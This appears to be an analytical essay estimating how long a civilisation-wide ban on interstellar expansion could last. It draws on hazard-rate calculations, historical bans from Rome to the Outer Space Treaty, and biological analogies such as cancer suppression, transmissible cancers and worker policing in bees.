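| Chance per year that a ship gets past the patrols | Median life of the ban without sentries | Median life with sentries |
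|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 63,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 years | 69,000 years |

Sentries make a weak ban about nine times as durable, but they make a strong one about a tenth as durable because they might found colonies themselves. A ban that has to last for millions of years needs very good patrols at home, so it would probably be better off without sentries. Even if no ship ever got past the patrols, a ban with 10,000 sentries would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if each sentry's chance of founding a colony were below about 7 in 100 billion per year.

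Simpler machines would be safer. A sentry with a telescope, a few missiles and no tools couldn't start a colony, although it would eventually break down. The enforcer could also watch nearby stars through large telescopes at home. These couldn't start a colony either, but the enforcer would see a landing 10 light years away 10 years late.

### Expansion that nobody can see

In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (2023), the writer Magnus Vinding considers aliens who have spread a long way but are silent or only occasionally visible. They might want to learn how life and civilisations develop, since this could help them whatever their other goals, and they would learn more by staying out of sight. An enforcer could use a similar approach to prevent escapes, placing small outposts at every star within reach and leaving the stars and planets almost untouched.

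A distant astronomer who saw a galaxy that looked untouched couldn't tell whether its inhabitants had kept to a ban and stayed at home or had quietly occupied all of it. The two would also be much the same to a dissident who wanted to found an independent colony.

Quiet expansion would still carry all the internal risks of having many outposts. An outpost that began to use its star's energy freely could soon outgrow its restrained neighbours. To stop it, they would have to notice and act together while they still had the advantage. That might be possible if they greatly outnumbered it, but each would have to stay loyal and ready to fight.

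Vinding calls many of these claims speculative. They are more useful as a caution about what we can infer from an empty sky than as evidence that any civilisation behaves this way.

### One authority across a galaxy

The astronomer Duncan Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, studied whether civilisations across a galaxy could end up with one shared policy. The zoo hypothesis, which holds that aliens have agreed not to contact us, requires such a policy, because a single message or spacecraft would break the agreement. One suggestion is that the oldest civilisation passes its culture on to the next, and so on. Forgan tested this with the quantity

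H = c²(Δt)² − d²

where Δt is the time between the appearance of one civilisation and the next, and d is the distance between them. If H is positive, signals from the older civilisation can reach the younger one before it becomes technologically advanced. If H is negative, the younger one develops its own customs first.

In a simulation with few civilisations, the gaps between them were as long as 300 million years, but the chain still broke at least once in each of 30 runs. Two civilisations that appear at nearly the same time, far apart, are enough to break it. With more civilisations, the gaps were shorter and the chain broke more often.

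Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, counted the separate groups that civilisations form. In runs with 500 civilisations, a single group formed only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average. Forgan's overall conclusion is stricter. For a single group to form, all civilisations must last much longer than a million years and arise close together in time, so one very old civilisation isn't enough to unite the rest.

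These are simple models, and Forgan says they can't predict how groups would behave once they met. The models also concern civilisations that develop separately. The outposts of a single enforcer would start with the same rule, so they wouldn't need to reach an agreement, but the delays would make it hard to correct any outpost that later abandoned it.

If an outpost 20,000 light years away decides to allow colonies, orders from home can't reach it for 40,000 years. By then, settlers spreading at 1% of the speed of light will have advanced 400 light years. If the government instead sends a fleet at a tenth of the speed of light, the settlers will have advanced 2,200 light years by the time it reaches the outpost.

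One government therefore couldn't run a ban across a galaxy from its capital. It would need local forces everywhere that could act without asking permission, as the separate patrols of a simpler ban might. If the goals of these local forces changed, they could also act on their new goals without permission.

### Neighbours and the ageing Sun

Some threats to a ban could come from outside, such as from an alien civilisation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite estimates that we probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on quite favourable assumptions about alien life. That would leave plenty of time for a ban to last millions of years.

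Vinding thinks an older civilisation could be much closer. If an average of one advanced civilisation arises in every sphere with a radius of 300 million light years, one from another galaxy could already have reached us. The more distant sky could still look untouched, because the light we see from it left before civilisations there had spread. Vinding claims only that we shouldn't dismiss this possibility, not that it has happened. Such a civilisation could end a ban by invading the home system or helping dissidents leave. It could also keep everyone at home after their own government had stopped caring about the ban.

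A civilisation confined to one star would be badly placed to resist. Without breaking the ban, it could improve its chances by moving people off its planets and scattering them around the star on unpredictable orbits. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly have such backups within 1,000 years.

The Sun sets a more predictable limit. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give 1 to 2 billion years until changes in the Sun kill off complex life on Earth, and 7 to 8 billion until the Sun consumes the planet. Even Hanson's shorter figure of half a billion years is 500 times as long as a ban meant to last a million years.

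A civilisation could survive for a long time without leaving its home star. People could move to artificial habitats further from the Sun, or shade the Earth. They could also remove hydrogen from the Sun and burn it in fusion reactors, which Wiblin suggests as a way to power mobile habitats for billions of years. But one star holds a limited amount of fuel, and when it runs out, the government will have to choose between giving up the ban and letting its civilisation die.

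Spreading to a few neighbouring systems, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose, would break a strict ban. The founders might instead allow a single move, in which everyone leaves for the same new star, leaving nobody behind. Energy would not prevent this, since moving 10 billion people at 1% of light speed, with 100 tonnes of ship for each, would take about as much energy as the Sun now gives out in 12 seconds, plus whatever the ships needed to brake. But everyone who had wanted to leave would then be aboard a starship, and the patrols would have to make sure that every ship stopped at the agreed star.

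## What happened to past bans on expansion

Rulers have often forbidden their subjects to settle new land, trade overseas or leave the country. Four such rules, from Rome, China, Japan and British North America, have ended. Two treaties, on Antarctica and outer space, are still in force. None of the six closely matches a ban on expansion to other stars, but they give some idea of how long such rules last and what ends them.

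### Advice from a dead emperor

When Augustus died in AD 14, he left written instructions for his successor Tiberius and the Roman public. According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 56.33), he advised them never to enlarge the empire, because a larger one would be hard to guard and they might lose what they already had. Five years earlier, German tribes had destroyed three of his legions, and Rome had few soldiers to spare. Some Romans suspected that he also didn't want a successor to outdo him. Dio adds that Augustus had always followed this principle himself, but he had conquered Egypt, northern Spain and much of the Danube valley.

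Only respect for Augustus enforced his advice against expansion. Tiberius mostly kept to it, although he turned the dependent kingdom of Cappadocia into a province in AD 17. Caligula planned an invasion of Britain and gave it up. Claudius, who became emperor in AD 41 with no military reputation, invaded two years later. Suetonius writes in *The Life of Claudius, 17* that Claudius wanted the glory of a real triumph, the procession that honoured a victorious general, and thought Britain the best place to earn one. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History, 60.23*, he spent only sixteen days there before going home to celebrate. The advice had lasted 29 years, and Rome then held much of Britain for more than three and a half centuries.

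Augustus had also told the Romans never to let public business depend on one person. They ignored this too, so the limit on the empire could last only as long as each emperor preferred it to a conquest of his own.

### Smugglers on the Chinese coast

The Ming emperors of China had laws and officials to enforce their ban. In December 1371 the first of them, Hongwu, ordered that "not a single plank is allowed out to sea" (quoted in *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay*, 2019). Pirates were raiding the coast, some allied with rivals he had defeated to take the throne. He also wanted all foreign trade to go through official missions that brought tribute to his court.

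The ban applied only to private voyages. Between 1405 and 1433 the court sent its own huge fleets, under Admiral Zheng He, as far as East Africa. Senior officials resented these voyages because they had to fund them while the emperor kept the profits. When an eight-year-old came to the throne in 1435, the officials closed the naval offices and broke up the ocean-going ships or converted them into boats unfit for the deep sea. Several later emperors wanted to send out fleets again, but none managed it. Getting rid of the ships had made the policy much harder to reverse than an order alone would have.

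However, they had only the court to stop, and private merchants soon took over much of the trade despite severe penalties. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* also quotes an edict by the Tianshun emperor (reigned 1457–1464) that forbade people in two coastal regions to build ocean-going ships, threatened offenders with the most extreme punishment, and condemned their families to military service on the frontier. But most recorded smuggling cases up to 1529 involved local officials or military officers. Coastal governments wanted the income, and from 1437 some persuaded the court to allow fishing, which provided cover for voyages abroad.

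Stricter enforcement made piracy worse. After the Ming court cracked down in 1550, pirate attacks rose from about one a year to about thirty, according to the Independent Institute's *What Can We Learn From 16th Century Pirates?*. The figures come from Kung and Ma's *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (2014), which found that the rise was 1.3 times greater in coastal areas better suited to producing silk, where merchants had more trade to lose. Many of the pirates were former merchants who went back to trading once it was legal.

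In 1567 the court allowed private trade, within limits. Historians have usually seen this as giving in to demands from the coast. Lim argues in *From Haijin to Kaihai* that the court had been moving towards it gradually and accepted the reality of trade on its own terms. Either way, the dynasty gave up its ban after 196 years without losing a war or falling from power, because the ban was doing too much harm to its other aims.

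### Leaving Japan

The closest historical parallel to a ban on departure comes from Japan. In 1635 the Tokugawa shogunate, the country's military government, forbade Japanese ships to sail to foreign countries. *Regulating Foreign Relations* (Vaporis 2012) translates the order, which set the death penalty for anyone who went abroad in secret or came home after living abroad. The shogunate had already banned the building of ocean-going ships.

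Japan's Tokugawa shogunate feared Catholic missionaries and their Japanese followers, and it wanted to keep regional lords from buying European guns. It didn't want to end foreign trade, and Vaporis points out that trade with China and Korea grew after the shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639.

Thousands of Japanese were already living in Southeast Asia, in towns in Siam, Vietnam and the Philippines. The ban cut them off from new arrivals, and within a few generations their communities had merged into the local population. The settlers were mostly men living among much larger populations, so their colonies could disappear without an attack. Colonists at an empty star would have nobody to merge with, so an enforcer couldn't expect their colony to disappear in the same way.

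The ban gained authority as it aged. The rulers who imposed it hadn't meant to isolate Japan, according to Vaporis, but in time people came to see isolation as the country's ideal state. When Western diplomats asked for changes in the nineteenth century, officials called the policy "ancestral law". This is good evidence for Hanson's idea that a society adapts to the rules of an old government, since people still valued the rule after the original danger from missionaries had largely passed. But this took about two centuries of peace, and even then officials could be flexible. Nakahama Manjirō, a fisherman rescued by an American whaling ship, came home in 1851 after ten years abroad. The authorities questioned him and later employed him for his knowledge of English.

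Respect for the rule did not protect it from foreign warships. The United States forced a diplomatic treaty on the shogunate in 1854 and a commercial one in 1858. The ban on travel lasted a little longer, but it was much easier to break with foreign ships in Japanese ports. In 1863 five young samurai secretly left to study in Britain, including Itō Hirobumi, who later became Japan's first prime minister. The shogunate ended the ban after 231 years when it announced in May 1866 that it would issue passports, and a treaty reprinted in the *Directory and Chronicle* confirmed that all Japanese subjects could use them to travel abroad. Yamamoto (2017), in *Japan's Passport System and the Opening of Borders, 1866–1878*, writes that the government was afraid of losing control and that the passports were a belated endorsement of secret travel, which was already increasingly common.

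### A line along the Appalachians

Britain tried to stop settlers from expanding over land, where they needed no ships. It had won a vast area of North America from France in the Seven Years' War, and many prominent people in Britain and the colonies wanted to develop the Ohio Valley. Macmillan's *The Royal Proclamation of 1763* recounts how more cautious people prevailed after Native Americans attacked British forts in the summer of 1763. In October George III forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. Only the Crown could buy land there, and traders needed a licence.

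In the Royal Proclamation of 1763, George III forbade his colonial governors to grant land west of the Appalachians "for the present", until he decided otherwise. Many colonists didn't expect the ban to last. In 1767 George Washington privately called it a temporary expedient to calm the Indians, and asked a surveyor to look for good land west of the line.

The British army had too few soldiers to guard the 1763 Proclamation Line, which ran the length of the colonies. Troops burned squatters' cabins in what is now western Pennsylvania, and the squatters came back. In 1768 British officials negotiated treaties that moved the boundary west, and in 1772 the army abandoned Fort Pitt, its main post on the upper Ohio, to save money. The line worked better against land speculators than against squatters, because speculators needed a legal title to sell the land. Colonists at another star would be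 like the squatters, because they could live there whether or not anyone at home recognised their claim.

The American Battlefield Trust's *Royal Proclamation of 1763* describes the proclamation as the first of a series of British measures that tightened control of the colonies and contributed to their break with Britain. Britain gave up the territory south of the Great Lakes when it recognised American independence in 1783, and the new country encouraged people to settle there. The ban therefore lasted at most 20 years.

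### Land that no country may claim

The two treaties restrict governments rather than their subjects. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and it took effect in 1961. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces had fired over the heads of a British landing party. To freeze the dispute, Article IV leaves the old claims as they were, forbids new or larger ones, and prevents anything a country does while the treaty is in force from strengthening its case. The United States and the Soviet Union also wanted to keep each other's military bases out, and the treaty lets its main members inspect one another's stations at any time.

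The freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica has held for 65 years, though countries still prepare for its possible end. Partly to support its claim, Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases, where she gave birth in 1978. Argentina and Australia have sent data to the United Nations on the seabed off the territory they claim. A separate agreement bans mining, and from 2048 any of the main members can request a conference to review it.

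Nobody has found a way to make much money on the Antarctic mainland, and everyone who lives there depends on supplies from elsewhere. The freeze has therefore never come under the kind of pressure that merchants put on the Ming court.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 applies a stricter rule to the Moon and other celestial bodies, where no country yet had a claim to preserve. The United States and the Soviet Union were racing to the Moon, and each had reason to fear that the other would get there first and claim it. Article II bars countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It doesn't ban settlements, so a country could build a self-sufficient town on Mars as long as it didn't claim the land. It is less clear whether Article II would bind the town if it declared independence.

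More than 110 countries have joined the Outer Space Treaty, and Article II, which bars them from claiming territory in space, is still in force in 2026. No member has withdrawn, although any of them could with a year's notice. No inspectorate or court enforces the ban, and so far countries have kept to it mainly because of the cost of spaceflight.

Some governments now read the article more narrowly. A 2015 US law lets American companies own the material they mine in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch without owning the ocean. About 60 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles from 2020. Under the accords, mining is not in itself appropriation, and countries can set up "safety zones" around their operations. In 2025 the acting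 head of NASA warned that the first country to put a nuclear reactor on the Moon might declare a keep-out zone around it. If such a zone were permanent, it would be hard to tell from territory.

### Six rules and a rough hazard rate

| Rule | Who made it and why | Enforcement | How long it held | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to enlarge the Roman Empire | Augustus, to avoid overstretching the army | None | 29 years (AD 14–43) | A successor's wish for glory |
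| Ming ban on private sea trade | The Hongwu emperor, to stop pirates and control trade | Severe punishments, but corrupt local officials | 196 years (1371–1567) | Smuggling, piracy and cost |
| Tokugawa ban on leaving Japan | The shogunate, to suppress Christianity and control the lords | Death penalty and limits on shipbuilding | 231 years (1635–1866) | Foreign warships, then undercover travel |
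| Proclamation Line in North America | The British Crown, to avoid frontier wars | A few soldiers and the refusal of legal title | 20 years (1763–1783) | Settlers, cost and revolution |
| Antarctic Treaty, Article IV | Twelve countries, to prevent conflict over claims | Mutual inspection | 65 years so far | In force; countries keep their old claims alive |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article II | The United States, the Soviet Union and others, to prevent a race for territory | Diplomatic pressure only | 59 years so far | In force; mining laws and safety zones narrow its meaning |

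The six rules have been in force for 600 years in total, and four of them have ended. If the hazard rate is constant and the same for all of them, the best estimate is

h = 4/600

or about 1 in 150 per year. A ban with this hazard rate has an even chance of lasting 104 years and about a 1 in 800 chance of lasting a thousand. The rate is roughly twice the one at which whole civilisations ended in the list that Kipping and colleagues used.

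A ban would have an even chance of lasting a million years if its risk of ending were 7 in 10 million per year. The historical rate is nearly 10,000 times that. For a hundred million years, it is nearly a million times the rate required.

Some of the dates are debatable, but changing them makes little difference. If the Roman rule ended with the annexation of Cappadocia in AD 17 and the British one with the treaties of 1768, the rate rises only to about 1 in 140 per year. The small sample of four endings adds more uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 1 in 550 to 1 in 60 per year, and even the lower rate is about 2,600 times too high.

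That interval doesn't account for bias in the choice of cases, which are famous rules from well-documented countries. Many bans must have failed so quickly that few people remember them, and including those would raise the rate. The rate would also change if the list included bans that may have worked so well that nobody thought of them as bans, but in that case it would fall.

A sample this small could also easily miss an exceptionally durable ban. A ban with an annual hazard rate of 1 in 10 million would almost certainly last 231 years, but one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would also have a 79% chance of doing so. We therefore can't tell from the Tokugawa ban's long life which kind it was. The two treaties are even weaker evidence, because if they have the same constant hazard rate, their combined 124 years without ending are compatible with any rate up to about 2.4% per year.

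These lifetimes overstate how well the bans worked, because each runs until the rule ended, not until someone first broke it. Colonists crossed the Proclamation Line almost immediately, and evasion of the Ming ban was widespread by the 1430s. A government can also reimpose a ban on sea trade, as China's next dynasty did from 1656 to 1684, because most ships eventually come home, whereas interstellar colonists might never return. On the other hand, crossing a mountain range or a strait is far easier than reaching another star, so a ban on interstellar expansion might face far fewer attempts to break it.

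The biggest difference is that all six rules had to work among rival powers. The Ming and Tokugawa governments ruled nearly all their own people, but not the foreign merchants who bought from smugglers or the navies that arrived in the 1850s. No government has ever tried to keep a ban while it had authority over everyone, so there is no historical record of how long such a ban would last.

### Whether the causes could be removed

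Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past instability is weak evidence against a lasting institution, because the institution could remove many of the causes of instability. Their examples of causes are foreign intervention, succession, new technology and internal rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and loyal machines would deal with succession and rebellion.

Japan fits this argument best. Foreigners forced open its ports and then provided the ships that made secret travel easy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a similar example: Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Under a world government, neither rule would have faced that threat. But we can't tell how much longer the travel ban would otherwise have lasted. It had lasted 219 years when the first treaty was signed, which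 is compatible with a chance of up to about 1.4% per year of ending from internal causes. A rate of 1.4% would be about 20,000 times too high for a ban to last a million years.

Augustus advised Rome not to expand its empire, but Claudius later invaded Britain for personal glory. A loyal AI that never handed over power would not have needed such glory. Nobody enforced Augustus's advice, however, so its failure is weak evidence about rules that somebody is willing to enforce.

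Loyal machines and a world government would have solved only part of the Ming court's problem. The machines wouldn't have taken bribes from smugglers, and under a world government the smugglers would have had no foreign ports to sail to. But the court eventually decided that the ban wasn't worth the trouble. A machine-run institution would avoid the same decision only if it ranked the ban above almost all its other goals, including peace. Its founders would have to choose that ranking at the start, and they might be reluctant to.

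In North America, enough surveillance and force could probably have stopped the squatters. British taxpayers wouldn't pay for that, while a dominant institution could do it cheaply. But the Crown never committed to a permanent line, so even loyal officials would have moved it when the king changed his mind.

The treaties are harder to judge because they haven't failed. Governments now interpret Article II for themselves and stretch its meaning, which an incorruptible interpreter could prevent. But each country accepts the limits partly to restrain the others, so removing rival powers might also remove the reason for keeping the treaties. A world government would need some other motive for leaving the land unclaimed.

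If these remedies removed 99% of the historical risk, the hazard rate would fall to about 1 in 15,000 per year, and a ban would have an even chance of lasting about 10,400 years. To give a ban an even chance of lasting a million years, they would have to remove about 99.99% of the risk without adding any new risk.

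## What biology shows about lasting limits on growth

Animals have limited the growth of their own cells for more than 500 million years, while the longest of the historical bans held for 231 years. Animals descend from single-celled organisms that multiplied independently, and many of the cells in an animal's body can still multiply. Cells that do so without restraint form a tumour, and a tumour that invades other tissue is a cancer.

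### How a body restrains its cells

Most human cells can divide only about 50 times. The protective ends of their chromosomes shorten with each division, and the cells make too little of the enzyme that would rebuild them. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) mention in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* that rodents heavier than 10 kg suppress the same enzyme. A cell with badly damaged DNA can also break itself down (apoptosis), and the immune system kills some of the abnormal cells that remain.

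The body's layout also helps limit the spread of mutant cells. The gut lining consists of tiny pits, each with its own few stem cells. The descendants of a mutant stem cell may take over their pit, but they have no clear way into the next one (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025, *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*). The body sheds most of the lining's other cells within days, along with any mutations they carry.

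These safeguards partly depend on one another. The gene TP53 helps to stop damaged cells from dividing and to trigger apoptosis, so many cells with dangerous mutations destroy themselves. Once a mutation disables TP53, others can build up quickly. According to *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology*, more than half of all cancers have a mutated TP53. Losing TP53 is a correlated failure, in which one fault weakens several safeguards at once. A ban on expansion would have the same weakness if its patrols, courts and weapons all relied on one alarm system.

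### How often the controls fail

About two in five Americans get a cancer diagnosis in their lifetime. *Chromosome‐level Asian elephant genome assembly and comparative genomics of long‐lived mammals* estimates that cancer causes 11 to 25% of human deaths. Among mammals that died in zoos and similar institutions, an average of 9.8% had a malignant tumour, and *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* gives a range across species from 0 to 41%.

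If a person has a 20% chance of dying of cancer over 80 years, the average hazard rate is about 1 in 360 per year. The historical bans ended at a rate of about 1 in 150 per year, so the human body's limits on growth are only about twice as reliable as those governments imposed. But the body's limits are much harder to maintain, because they must hold across several trillion cells, even excluding red blood cells, which can't divide. That works out to roughly one fatal failure a year for every thousand trillion cells.

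Cancer rates in humans and mice are much closer than the animals' sizes and lifespans would suggest, a puzzle known as Peto's paradox. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in 1977 that a human has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long. If every cell carried the same cancer risk each year, humans would face 30,000 times the risk that mice do.

Biologists have recently argued about whether Peto's paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, compared 263 species and found that larger ones do get more cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) reply in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto's point was how small the increase is. The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, because Butler and colleagues also conclude that birds and mammals evolved better control over cell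 growth as they became larger. They estimate that an Asian elephant gets about as much cancer as expected in an animal a tenth of its size. Dujon and colleagues reanalysed several datasets and found effects of body size in some groups of animals, but with a lot of uncertainty.

Elephants have about 20 extra copies of the gene TP53. Their cells self-destruct after less DNA damage than other mammals' cells do, and *How elephants beat cancer* describes an experiment in which adding the extra copies to mouse cells made the mouse cells more sensitive to damage too. Most of the copies are incomplete, so it isn't clear how much of the elephant's protection against cancer comes from them. Bowhead whales, which can live for about 200 years, seem to rely more on DNA repair (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026, *Insights into a long life without cancer*).

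This is encouraging for a large civilisation, because it means that enforcement can improve as the number of possible offenders grows. But in animals the improvement took many generations. Dog breeders produced very large breeds much faster, and *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* notes that deaths from cancer rise with size among dogs. If a civilisation grew quickly, its enforcement might likewise fail to keep up.

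### Starting again from one cell

Most animals begin life as a single cell. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, explain how this protects the next generation from mutations that make some cells multiply at the body's expense. When such a mutation arises in an animal, its body contains a mixture of normal and mutant cells by the time it reproduces. An offspring that grows from a normal cell is free of the mutation. If it grows from a mutant cell, all its cells carry the mutation, so none can live off normal neighbours, and the animal is likely to do badly in competition with healthy ones.

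Some human diseases follow this pattern. Certain mutations make the stem cells that produce sperm divide faster, so they become more common in a man's sperm as he ages. A child who inherits such a mutation has it in every cell, and it causes a developmental disorder.

Hydras, small freshwater relatives of jellyfish, can reproduce without a single-cell stage by growing buds that contain many of the parent's cells. In *De novo evolution of transmissible tumours in hydra*, Tissot, Meliani and colleagues (2024) bred hydras with tumours for four generations, using only offspring that had developed tumours. The share of buds that developed tumours rose from 35% to 84%. *First evidence for the evolution of host manipulation by tumors* describes other hydra tumours that have passed from parent to bud for more than 15 years. These tumours make their hosts grow extra tentacles. The hosts then catch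 more food and produce more buds, which spreads the tumours.

Cooperation has also broken down in a simpler organism, a fungus. When researchers let it evolve in conditions where separate individuals could fuse, mutants that exploited the others spread, as *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* reports.

The single-cell stage may not be essential, however. For decades, laboratories have kept some flatworms that reproduce only by splitting in two, and Howe and colleagues say they seem to function as well as worms that reproduce sexually. The stage may also have evolved for some reason other than removing mutant cells, though it would still remove them. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* presents a model in which releasing single cells is often the best way to reproduce simply because it keeps the parent as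 large as possible.

### Cells that got away

Most cancers die with the animal they started in. A few have spread to other animals as living cells and outlasted their original host by many years. Tissot and colleagues count 14 of these transmissible cancers in the wild: one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and 11 in clams, mussels and their relatives.

| Cancer | Estimated origin | How it spreads |
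|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4,000 to 8,500 years ago | Mainly mating |
| Soft-shell clam | About 420 years ago | Cells drifting in seawater |
| Tasmanian devil, first type | 1986 | Mainly biting |
| Tasmanian devil, second type | 2011 | Mainly biting |

The devil dates come from *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*. The clam estimate comes from Hart, Yonemitsu and colleagues (2023), who are confident only that the cancer is at least 187 years old (*Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam*). Distance has not contained these cancers. The dog cancer has reached at least 90 countries, and *Atlantic to Pacific* reports that cancer cells from the east coast of North America caused a severe outbreak among clams near Seattle.

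Escape is still extremely rare. To spread to another animal, cancer cells have to leave the body, survive the journey, settle in the new host and avoid its immune system. If an average of 100 million dogs have been alive over the past 6,000 years, one known escape works out to about one per 600 billion dog-years. The true rate could be higher, because other lineages may have died out before anyone noticed them.

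Colonists would also have to leave their star system, survive the journey and settle. But an empty destination would have no immune system to attack them, so they would avoid one of the main obstacles.

An escape also has different consequences. Dogs, like every other species, still control their own cells thousands of years after one dog's cells escaped. But a ban on expansion fails at the first escape, even if everyone else keeps obeying it.

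### Bees that police one another

Honeybees enforce a limit on reproduction among whole animals. The queen lays almost all the eggs, but workers can lay unfertilised ones, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs, and they attack workers whose ovaries have developed. Biologists call this worker policing.

One explanation is that workers pass on more of their own genes by removing each other's eggs. A queen mates with many males, so most workers in a colony are half-sisters, and a worker shares more genes on average with the queen's sons than with a half-sister's sons. The other explanation is that the colony works less efficiently if its workers spend their time laying eggs. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) summarises evidence that efficiency matters as well as relatedness.

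A ban on expansion could use the same arrangement. If rival groups each feared that another would found the first colony, they would have a reason to watch one another, and the ban wouldn't depend on a separate patrol service whose staff might lose interest. However, the groups would have to remain rivals, or they might agree to leave together. Even if they stayed rivals, one might decide that it was safest to leave first.

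Policing can also fail suddenly if offenders use a new method. Workers of the Cape honeybee of South Africa can produce daughters without mating. Since 1990, the descendants of a single Cape worker have invaded colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. They lay eggs there, and the host colony loses its queen and eventually dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* puts the losses at thousands of colonies a year across about 275,000 square kilometres. The host subspecies has some resistance, but its policing evolved mainly to deal with its own workers.

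### A rule that is fatal to break

The genetic code has lasted even longer than the controls on animal cells, though it isn't a limit on growth. Cells build proteins by reading DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and the code determines which building block each codon stands for. Almost all living things use the same code. *What Froze the Genetic Code?* (Ribas de Pouplana, Torres and Rafels-Ybern, 2017) reports that it has stayed mostly stable for over three billion years.

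No separate mechanism keeps the genetic code from changing. Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, suggested that it stopped changing because so much came to depend on it. A mutation that gave one codon a new meaning would alter every protein that used that codon at once, and the organism would usually die. The exceptions fit this explanation. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* cites a survey that lists 23 variant codes, and variants are especially common where there are few genes to disrupt, such as in the energy-producing parts of cells and in bacteria with very small genomes.

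Founders could try to protect a ban in a similar way, by making everything in their civilisation depend on home. They might design every machine and digital mind to stop working without a regular signal from the home star. Anyone who left would then die, so no patrol would have to catch them.

But such dependence would protect a ban less well than it protects the genetic code. A new code offers an organism little benefit, whereas a new star system offers colonists enormous resources, so they would keep looking for a way round it. They could also plan ahead, which evolution can't do. Biologists have already built organisms in which they changed every use of certain codons. These organisms survive, though *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand* says they grow or reproduce less well. Colonists might also accept worse machines if that allowed them to leave.

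### Why the rules outlast the animals

Animals with working controls on cell growth leave more offspring than animals without them, and the offspring inherit the controls. Suppose that 1,000 animals each have an independent 20% chance of dying of cancer before they can reproduce. The chance that all of them die this way is 0.2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁹⁹. On average, 800 survive, and their offspring can replace the 200 that died. The controls can therefore last for hundreds of millions of years, even though no single animal maintains them for more than a few centuries.

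Replacement also improves the rule. Elephants with stronger defences against cancer left more descendants, so those defences spread without any elephant having to work out how to prevent cancer.

If a civilisation has only one government and its ban fails, no rival with a better-designed ban will take over the territory. Its hazard rate is that of a single body rather than a species, and if its patrol service decays, competition won't correct the problem. The long history of cancer suppression is therefore good evidence that a rule can last when many units compete to keep it, but gives little support to the idea that a lone enforcer could make one last.

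Having many civilisations would not solve the problem, because selection between them would favour expansion. Selection between animals favours control over cell growth, since an animal usually dies without it. But if a civilisation loses control of its colonists, it expands, and its descendants come to outnumber everyone who stayed at home.

A government might instead divide its territory into many separately policed habitats and replace the police in any that became lax, but extra habitats would help only if a ship had to get past several of them to leave. Otherwise, one lax habitat could let out a ship that ended the ban for everyone, whereas a sick elephant doesn't usually make other elephants sick. If each of 100 habitats had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of letting a ship escape, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000 per year, and the ban would have only an even chance of lasting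 about 690 years.

### Whether resets could do the same work

A machine-run institution might avoid the need for rivals by regularly replacing its judges with fresh copies of a stored original. This resembles the single-cell stage, since both discard changes that have built up during use. Resets can also be more accurate than reproduction, because a digital copy can be exact, while a human child typically starts life with dozens of new mutations.

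The resemblance is weaker if each fresh judge needs a long briefing from its predecessors, because the judge is then more like a hydra's bud, which takes many of its parent's cells with it. The briefing could pass on drift, as a parent hydra can pass a tumour to its bud. The influences that spread most easily would best survive each reset.

Resets also depend on an institution's staff, who could postpone one or quietly replace the original with a version they preferred. An animal that reproduces sexually can't skip the single-cell stage, because sperm and egg are single cells. With one reset every 1,000 years, a ban would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if each reset had less than about a 7 in 10,000 chance of ending the ban. That may well be achievable if the procedure is simple and several independent groups check it.

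A flaw in the original is harder to remove. The single-cell stage passes a mutation in the founding cell to every cell of the new body, and the species loses the mutation only because that body does worse than others. Resetting an institution also copies its founders' mistakes, but there is no healthier institution to replace it.

Suppose the founders have a 90% chance of storing a sound original, and that a flawed one would let a colony ship leave about once every 100,000 years. If resets removed every other danger, the ban would have about a 90% chance of lasting a million years. If the original were flawed, the ban would almost certainly fail in that time, however often the institution reset itself. By contrast, among 1,000 independent animals with the same odds, the roughly 900 sound ones could replace the 100 or so flawed ones.

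The founders could improve their odds by imitating this competition before choosing an original. They might design 1,000 different enforcers, simulate attempts to escape from each, and keep only those that stopped every attempt. This would achieve some of what selection between bodies does, and much faster. But a simulation removes only the enforcers that fail against methods its designers thought to include, whereas a real disease can kill an animal even if nobody foresaw it. For example, an enforcer tested only against ordinary workers laying male eggs could pass every test and still have no defence against the Cape honeybee.
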